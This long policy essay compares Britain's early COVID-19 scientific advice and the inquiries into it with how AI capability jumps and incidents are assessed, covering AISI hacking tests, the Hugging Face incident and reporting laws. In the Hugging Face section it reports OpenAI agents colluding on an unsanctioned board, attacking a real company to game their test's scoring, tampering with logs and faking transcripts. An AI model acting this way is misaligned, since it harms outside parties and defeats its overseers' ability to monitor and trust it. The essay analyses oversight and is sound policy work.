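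At least one modeller, Steven Riley of Imperial College London, wanted the government to change course sooner. In a paper dated 9 March, he urged it to replace its strategy with intense measures such as lockdown, according to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). SAGE took another week to reach a similar position. Graham Medley's estimate of a two-day delay covered only the time needed to agree on a statement, and a committee can take much longer to accept a dissenting view.

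Some officials also worried that people would tire of restrictions that began too early, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". Hallett cites it as an example of advice that nobody was clearly accountable for, because Downing Street and the Cabinet Office had their own behavioural specialists in addition to SAGE's.

Evans still considers the failure mainly political. Ministers could have asked SAGE to set out the risks of acting too early and too late, but they let it keep looking for certainty. The government's guidance already listed policy options and differences of opinion among the things SAGE should cover. But the scientists had that guidance too. Evans also worked only from public documents and interviewed no one. His evidence suggests that SAGE and ministers shared the blame for the first half of March more evenly than he concludes.

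The government deserves more of the blame for the poor data. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that nobody began testing a random sample of the population until 25 April. Laboratories could process about 1,500 tests a day by 11 March, and the researchers think a useful survey would have needed only a fraction of the capacity available later that month. SAGE had been asking for better surveillance since February. Even a rough survey in early March would have shown that the UK was further into the epidemic than the official count implied.

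### Two verdicts on the same weeks

In their October 2021 joint report, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, the House of Commons health and science committees called the early response one of the most important public health failures the UK had ever experienced. They said official scientific advisers had proposed the gradual approach and all four UK governments had adopted it.

The committees blamed groupthink. Scientists and ministers had planned for a disease like flu, doubted that the public would accept a long lockdown, and paid too little attention to countries in East Asia that were acting very differently. The committees wanted ministers to question scientific advice more robustly, and wanted SAGE to draw on more experts from abroad.

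This fits the minutes well. SAGE took its worst case from a flu plan, and Evans found that it had plenty of epidemiologists but few public health specialists. Jeremy Hunt, one of the committee chairs, had been health secretary until 2018, so he had some interest in criticising what happened after he left. But the MPs also criticised the earlier planning.

Hallett described the four governments' response as "too little, too late". She thought they had enough warning in February to act with urgency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary of her findings said that the health department had given misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. None of the four governments had planned for a lockdown. Hallett concluded that they had to impose one by mid-March, but only because they had failed to act earlier.

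She was much kinder to SAGE. She said it had given "high-quality advice at extreme pace", and that the government's lack of clear objectives had held it back. GO-Science had gone further, arguing in a submission released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that SAGE was "fit for purpose" and needed refinement but no fundamental change.

Hallett's praise for SAGE fits its two years of work as a whole better than its advice in early March, when it misjudged how fast the epidemic was growing. The MPs judged those weeks more accurately. Hallett's criticism of ministers is strongest on preparation, because they did not need a precise forecast to order more tests or draft plans for a lockdown they hoped to avoid.

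### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's most quoted finding is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modelled the epidemic separately in England's seven health service regions, covering care homes, hospitals and the wider community. They fitted the model to recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys of blood donors, then reran it with measures starting earlier.

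In the rerun, estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model is right, the number of lives saved relative to that first estimate could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000. Locking down a week later would have raised the toll to 132,800.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%. These figures are roughly consistent with cases doubling twice a week, since each week gained would then leave about a quarter as many. The paper also estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths by 1 June, and that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

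Both studies in effect assume that people would have responded to measures introduced a week earlier much as they responded to the actual ones. That may be optimistic, because fewer people had died by then and the news from Italy was less frightening.

Critics also objected to how the Inquiry presented the number. The executive summary of Hallett's report said modelling had "established" the saving. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled fact, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026).

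The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed that the wording was too strong. It had also checked with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, what the team had simulated. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*, it explained that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He said Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence she had heard and did not depend on one model.

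The regulator's second point means that ministers could not have prevented these deaths even if they had followed SAGE's advice immediately and in full. To save the estimated number of lives, they would have had to ask everyone to avoid unnecessary contact on 9 March and order a lockdown on 16 March. SAGE did not call for general social distancing as soon as possible until 16 March.

Wood and colleagues question whether the lockdown caused infections to fall. They worked backwards from daily hospital deaths, allowing for the three to four weeks that usually separate infection and death, and found that new infections in England had started to fall before lockdown began on 23 March. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun also suggested this. Wood and colleagues then applied the death-based method to ten countries, including Sweden, which never had a full lockdown.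 Infections started to fall at the moment of lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second.

They argue that Knock and colleagues' model could not have detected an earlier fall, because it let the trend in transmission change only at set dates linked to government policy. When they reran the analysis with a more flexible curve, infections peaked before lockdown. They also changed other settings, so the curve may not explain the whole difference.

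If they are right, voluntary measures and people's own caution did more than the original model implies. That would weaken the case for a compulsory lockdown, but timing would still have mattered, because voluntary measures would also have prevented more infections if they had begun sooner. Hallett herself thought that an earlier start might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

Other critics say that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed the deaths. Spiked's *Locking down sooner was not the answer* (2021) argued that it would have produced a bigger second wave. Knock and colleagues accept that this could have happened if the autumn restrictions had not also come earlier. They estimate that R during England's November lockdown was 0.88, but would have been about 1.05 without the immunity people had gained in the first wave. With less immunity, infections might have kept rising even during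 that lockdown.

However, people who caught the virus later were less likely to die. The death rate among those infected fell from about 1% to 0.8% over the first wave, probably because treatment improved and hospitals were under less strain. Vaccination began in December. Over the whole pandemic, probably fewer than 23,000 lives would have been saved unless the government had also handled the autumn better, but it is hard to believe the number would have been zero.

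### Sweden and four other countries

Inquiries elsewhere examined quite different advisory systems and found some of the same weaknesses.

| Inquiry | Main advisers | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Corona Commission (final report 2022) | The Public Health Agency | Ministers depended too heavily on one agency and should have acted more firmly in February and March 2020 | Ministers should lead from the start and look beyond a single agency |
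| Norway's Coronavirus Commission (first report 2021) | The Institute of Public Health and the Directorate of Health | The shutdown of 12 March 2020 was right, but the Directorate took a decision that belonged to the government | Ministers should make such decisions themselves |
| Dutch Safety Board (first report 2022) | The Outbreak Management Team, made up mainly of medical specialists | Ministers leaned heavily on the team, and a focus on hospitals left nursing homes exposed | Separate advice from decisions more clearly and consult other fields |
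| Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry (2024) | A committee of federal and state health officials | Early action saved lives, but plans were inadequate and poorly explained rules later damaged trust | A permanent disease control centre, broader advice and more openness about evidence |
| New Zealand's Royal Commission, phase one (2024) | The health ministry and other senior officials | Eliminating the virus worked well at first, but the government did too little planning for what would follow | Stronger central responsibility for pandemic planning |

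Swedish agencies are unusually independent of ministers, and the government mostly followed the Public Health Agency's advice. The Commission objected that one person, the agency's director-general, was ultimately responsible for its assessments. It supported Sweden's preference for voluntary measures, which left people freer than in many other countries. But it thought the government should have briefly closed places such as restaurants and shopping centres in March 2020.

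Both sides in the lockdown debate cite Sweden's record. Modellers at Imperial College London had projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths there if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. Wood and colleagues note that the actual number was below 6,000. This error seriously weakens that forecast and is a reason for caution about other estimates of what would have happened under a different policy. But by the summer of 2020 Sweden's death rate was roughly ten times Norway's. Across 2020 and 2021, its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe, though its Nordic neighbours also did well. Sweden's results give little support to waiting to act in the first weeks, though they do not show that a full lockdown was essential.

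Adding more advisers would not necessarily have made Sweden act faster. The UK's SAGE included dozens of scientists from many institutions, and they still favoured a gradual approach until mid-March. Norway acted quickly partly because officials went further than its Institute of Public Health had recommended, including by closing every school. Norway's Commission approved of the result but criticised how the government made the decision. If the virus had proved mild, an inquiry could easily have judged the same decision more harshly.

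Calendar dates can mislead when comparing how quickly countries locked down. New Zealand went into full lockdown on 25 March, two days after the UK, but nobody there had yet died of the disease, whereas the UK had already recorded hundreds of deaths. New Zealand's remoteness and later first cases gave its ministers time that British ministers did not have, though they still had to decide to use it.

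### What an inquiry can establish

A public inquiry can find out who knew what and when, because it can obtain private messages and question ministers under oath. It has no equally good way to find out what would have happened if those people had acted differently. Its witnesses also know how the pandemic turned out and have reputations to protect. Scientists who say in 2023 that they wanted faster action may be right, but the minutes from March 2020 are better evidence of what they advised.

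Governments also decide what an inquiry may examine. Australia's terms of reference excluded decisions the states made on their own, including many lockdowns and school closures. New Zealand left most disputes over vaccines and the 2021 lockdowns to a second phase of its inquiry, which had new commissioners and was due to report in February 2026. That phase dealt more with later decisions than with the speed of the first response.

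A good outcome also doesn't show that a government was well prepared. In December 2021 SAGE's modellers warned that the Omicron variant might put hospitals under unsustainable pressure without early restrictions. The government declined to lock down again, and the number of patients in hospital stayed far below the main projections. Hallett still criticised all four governments for having no detailed plan for a variant that could evade the vaccines, because the outcome would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

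That standard is fair, and it also applies to February 2020. A worst case of 480,000 deaths justified paying for a national testing survey and a lockdown plan, even if neither turned out to be needed. Deciding whether to close the country in early March was much harder, because the cost was enormous and SAGE was not yet recommending it.

### Changes since the inquiries

The inquiries broadly agree that governments need permanent staff and plans, advice from fields other than medicine, and ministers who say what they are trying to achieve. Governments have found it easier to create new bodies and procedures than to promise clear objectives.

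Australia has made the largest institutional change. Its Centre for Disease Control became an independent statutory agency on 1 January 2026, so the country now has specialists who work between emergencies as well as during them. In 2022 the Dutch government added a second advisory team, alongside the medical one, to consider the social and economic effects of pandemic measures.

The UK Government said in March 2026 that it had changed SAGE's guidance so that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be invited to observe from the start of an emergency. Their chief medical officers will be invited when the emergency affects public health. In April 2025 the government also rewrote its crisis manual, the Amber Book, to recommend two Cabinet committees for a major crisis, one for strategy and one for operations. Officials have drafted separate operating plans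 for each catastrophic risk.

These changes address a real weakness. Patrick Vallance told the Inquiry that from March to May 2020 it was unclear how scientific advice was reaching the ministerial groups the government had just created. A standing structure should prevent that confusion. But ministers never told the advisers what level of infections or deaths they would accept, and that could just as easily happen again with a new committee.

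## How sudden AI advances and incidents are assessed now

AI has no worldwide counterpart to the Emergency Committee. No treaty obliges a government or company to report a sudden advance in AI capabilities, and no international official has the job of convening scientists when one occurs. Fast judgements come mainly from a British government institute and a few non-profit groups, which usually need the cooperation of the companies whose systems they are judging. Two international panels also assess AI, but more slowly.

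### The international panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer.

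The panel's main task is to summarise existing research once a year, without telling governments what to do. Its co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year. The panel cannot make a company hand over a model or internal records, so it would have to rely mostly on public information in the first weeks after an incident.

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate its advisers, and around 100 experts contribute. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Because the field was changing too fast for a yearly publication, Bengio's team also issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

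The report usefully records how the evidence has changed. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the first edition discussed AI-assisted hacking largely as a hypothetical danger, while the second described real attacks. But the second edition appeared two months before the model that caused this year's first big alarm about hacking, and even an interim update takes weeks to write.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing an official alarm. It lets a panel of independent scientists send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer.

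### Groups that can act within weeks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science department, which appoints its leaders. Several companies let AISI test their models, though no law requires them to. It often gets access to a model before the public does and can sometimes test it with the safeguards switched off. The department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. People would ask about this kind of tie if a medical adviser had it, but it is not evidence that AISI softens its findings.

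METR, a non-profit in California that depends on donations, measures what AI systems can do unaided and studies how they misbehave. Epoch AI, also a non-profit, tracks progress across the field, mostly using public data. Both groups choose their own experts, and governments have no duty to listen to them, so their influence depends on whether people trust their work.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Access to unreleased models | Recent speed |
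|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None by right | One summary a year |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with advisers nominated by governments | None by right | Yearly, with occasional updates |
| AISI | UK government | Yes, if the company agrees | Four days of testing, published 18 days later |
| METR | METR | Yes, if the company agrees | Six days on site, published within about a month |
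| Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Usually none | About nine weeks |

### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to a few large technology companies, which could use it to secure their own products. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy institute IAPS urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk that needed immediate action.

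Others suspected a sales pitch. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear how much humans had helped it find the flaws. The objection was reasonable, because Anthropic had chosen the tests, written the account of them, and stood to gain if people believed its model was uniquely powerful.

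AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview directly and published its results in April. It could work quickly because it had been building harder and harder hacking tests since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended, and Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

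AISI soon reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same 32-step company network test in six of ten attempts, up from three in ten for the first version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts the improvement could be luck, since two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The new version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had managed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version's three in ten on the company network. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

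Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 had launched without a catastrophe even though it scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI tried to settle the argument with *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June, about nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement. In it, four authors collected all the public evidence they could find.

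According to the summary on the research wiki jc-aiwiki, they concluded that the model's gain in exploiting flaws was real and large. It was about seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier models, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Its practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. The companies with access had reported many more flaws than usual, but they had also spent much more money looking for them, and the public data could not separate the effect of the model from that of the extra spending.

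This was a careful answer to a question that people had argued about loosely for two months, and it partly supported each side. It could not settle the complaint about how much humans had helped, because only Anthropic had those records. It also came too late to affect what Anthropic did next, because two days earlier the company had released Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards for general use.

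Epoch AI has also had ties to the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, paid for a mathematics test that Epoch AI built in 2024, and Epoch AI later admitted it should have disclosed the funding sooner. The Mythos review used public sources, so readers who doubt it could at least check them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

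- 7–13 July: About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchange more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them take part in the attack.
- 29 July: In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, are assessing how the agents behaved. The security company CrowdStrike is helping to check what they did to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the review.
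- 5 August: OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference.
- 26 August: METR and Redwood publish a 91-page analysis, and OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report.

OpenAI asked for the outside assessment and decided which days it would cover. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk did the work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could remove material before publication. According to the opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had cut nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it.

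The investigators added much to what the public knew. People had previously thought that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also examined the agents' motive, which seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. The motive matters because a company would take different precautions against agents that cheat on tests than against agents that want to steal data.

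About 7% of the transcripts they examined were fakes, noze reports, and the agents had also tried to tamper with logs. An investigator with only a few days and a selection of the files could easily mistake such a record for a true one.

Some readers objected to OpenAI's terms. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong forum's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while heavily restricting the investigators. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR had itself made a milder proposal a few weeks earlier, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under that proposal, companies would log such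 incidents routinely, and independent researchers would ideally investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation.

The objection about scope is strong. OpenAI covered the days before and after the chosen week in its own report, so nobody outside the company investigated in the same depth how the agents got into a position to attack, or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI also says in its technical report that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, so the two accounts were not fully separate. But METR could not insist on better terms, and if it had refused these, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account.

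Further disclosures soon showed that an assessment with a narrow scope can miss other incidents. On 26 September, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also interacted with several US government sites in unexpected ways. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and testing.

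OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, without waiting for that review. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused the model in early August because it triggered the company's safety protocols, but had released it by 4 September. That was nine days after METR's report. By November, OpenAI said it had cut live internet access from its most advanced training. California sued the company that month, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

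AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release for the kind of behaviour seen at Hugging Face, using simulations so that no real company was at risk. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that, with the filters that normally block such activity turned off, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The public could not read this until 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. AISI also listed several real incidents of this kind, including one during its own testing, so an assessor can cause an incident as well as investigate one.

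### Zero Energy, November and December 2026

Since Mythos Preview had beaten only a weakly defended network, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder test network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The network imitates that of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had deliberately put a weakness in earlier tests but did not put one in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way through.

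OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against hacking disabled, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
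| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, though they are also consistent with a true success rate of about 80%. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is more striking. AISI noted that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so underlying ability may have risen a little less than it appears to have in the table. The five hours reported in many headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of its median.

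AISI also disclosed that a network misconfiguration had mistakenly given the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI said they in effect started as an intruder who already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the next version of the test will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, to measure breaking in and moving around separately.

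The test had other limits. No security staff were watching the network or responding to attacks, and the network had no real users and was smaller than most companies'. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest security updates.

AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget might let the models do more. That is fair for an attacker already inside a network, but because of the setup error, the test did not establish a floor for getting in from outside. OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its top category for hacking risk, "Critical", partly because the model could plan and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target. AISI said its results supported the rating, but the models had skipped part of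 the first stage of such an attack. The rating is probably right, since taking over a hardened network without a password is very difficult, but the corrected test will be better evidence.

AISI published the error with the results, so readers could make this judgement for themselves. It was less open about its staff. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names a team but no individual authors, so outsiders cannot look up the testers' interests. They also could not compare the models with other companies' systems, which AISI plans to test on Zero Energy later.

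The official response came on the day of publication, when Peter Haigh told organisations in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI had changed the risks they all faced. The NCSC wanted them to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice was sensible whatever effect the setup error had, because the precautions are a small burden compared with a break-in. The NCSC had reviewed the design of the test, so its warning should not count as a second, independent opinion of the result.

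AISI's effect on OpenAI's launch is harder to judge. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier security work and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. But OpenAI had assigned the "Critical" rating itself by 17 November, and may well have taken these steps without AISI.

An outside review of the same model's biological risks had a clearer effect. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that an early version with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, before the launch, and published a summary on 2 December. The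 versions with full safeguards had always refused the requests, so the public might never have been exposed to the problem, but the advice arrived in time for OpenAI to fix it.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Two American states have set deadlines for AI developers to report safety incidents, and these reports could prompt an assessment without the developer asking for one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

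The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring or controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents' conduct counted as this kind of deception.

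A capability jump does not count as an incident, so the arrival of Mythos Preview and the Zero Energy results would not have triggered either reporting deadline. California does, however, separately require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

The deadlines also depend on the company noticing the incident, and OpenAI at first did not notice the Hugging Face attack. If it had discovered the attack on 13 July, California's deadline would have been 28 July, the day before OpenAI named METR as an investigator, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 16 July. California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Neither law requires the state to send independent experts to investigate.

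## Which pandemic lessons apply to AI, and which do not

A reporting deadline gets news of an AI incident to a government, but someone still has to judge how serious it is. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, warns that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan covers what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Several researchers want to fill this gap by borrowing from WHO and other emergency bodies. Others doubt that governments could agree on when to declare an AI emergency, or get the evidence to justify declaring one.

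### Proposals for an AI alarm

Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* proposes the system closest to WHO's and cites the IHR as a model. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens severe harm across borders and that no single country can handle. Governments would agree in advance on triggers and a severity scale, and name a global coordinator who could quickly bring experts together. Truby wants the UN to run this system without creating a new agency.

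The London policy institute Chatham House (2026) would instead build on government bodies such as AISI. It wants governments to give these bodies a formal role in crises and to adopt emergency powers that take effect under conditions set beforehand. It also proposes that allied countries form rapid-response teams like those the WHO sends to outbreaks, because it expects large multilateral meetings to be too slow for an emergency. It is probably right about speed, but a network of allies would leave out China, where some of the leading AI companies are based.

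Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that the UN produce broad reports over several years, to give the conclusions political legitimacy, and that a separate body led by independent scientists assess advanced AI every year. The two panels that now exist resemble this arrangement, but a yearly assessment is too slow for a minister who has to decide within two weeks.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed trigger, with three grades of incident: "escalate" for those that need international coordination, "alert" for those that call for shared information or support, and "discard" for the rest. It also borrows WHO's rule that a state must report even a single case of smallpox. An incident would escalate immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm, if a model helped someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, if a model's weights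 (the numbers that make it work) left the developer's control, or if the developer could no longer control the model.

The team tried this test on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The escalated cases included a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Truby thinks suspicion should be enough. There is a precedent in the IHR, which require states to report events that only may be emergencies. But so many people now use AI that suspicion alone would trigger the process constantly. Treating a suspected case as an "alert" would be a sensible compromise.

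Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and applied the test themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have graded some of them differently.

### Disputed thresholds and a disputed first brief

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that a threshold can itself block action if people disagree about where it lies or whether a model has crossed it. AI developers have published quite different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues also warn against planning for only one expected crisis, as the UK did when it prepared for flu and failed to anticipate a virus that spread from people without symptoms.

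Some researchers would start with what a government must be able to do in many different crises. In a pilot, they listed 65 such capabilities and rated 13. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered. The ratings are preliminary because the researchers made them themselves, at most twice per capability. The results still suggest that a government could set up an expert panel before settling every threshold.

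The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already tried to assess a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack ended, the panel published a short brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, without waiting for final editing. Its main finding was that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a goal the developers did not intend, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

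Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical mystery. They also called the panel's own workings opaque. The first criticism is a little unfair, because the panel did say that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. But it called the agents' hidden goals the graver concern and declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". In its announcement, the panel did not give a confidence rating for that statement or say whether all 40 members agreed with it.

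This disagreement matters for policy because governments could rely on inspections and liability law if the main problem was careless security, but better security would help only for a while if the main problem was how developers train agents.

### Seven features of pandemic advice

The comparisons below are original except where they name an author.

A trigger set in advance should work for AI if it only starts an assessment. In 2009, governments had vaccine contracts and national plans tied to WHO's phases, and several pleaded for delay. An AI company would have a similar reason to dispute a measurement that automatically stopped it from releasing a model. If the only result is that a panel meets, a false alarm takes up two weeks of some experts' time. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) goes further and calls for clear triggers for action before a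 crisis. Triggering action automatically is reasonable for minor, reversible steps such as a short delay to a release.

Britain could use a standing register of experts without creating a new body. The UK government activated SAGE for volcanic ash in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 and the Salisbury poisonings in 2018, and could do the same for an AI emergency. But finding independent experts may be harder than it was for COVID-19. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a massive cyberattack. The players wanted rapid analysis of whether AI agents were responsible, because they would have responded very differently to an attack by China or terrorists. Many of them noted that most of the AI talent worked in the private sector. A register would therefore be more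 useful if its members already had security clearance and had agreed terms of access with AI companies.

The H1N1 dispute showed that disclosing advisers' ties late does harm, and AI experts may have much larger ties. Shares in an employer, if their value depends on the panel's answer, are a much larger interest than a consultancy worth a few thousand dollars. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Sharing a donor with a company is a weaker tie than working for it, but readers should be able to weigh both.

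Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, propose choosing experts with no direct industry or government ties and letting companies advise them. Fiona Godlee proposed much the same for WHO. This arrangement suits AI well, because a company's engineers can explain how they built a model without voting on whether it is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted the EU's scientific panel to publish declarations of interest within two weeks at the latest. That would be too late for an emergency panel, which might already have reported by then.

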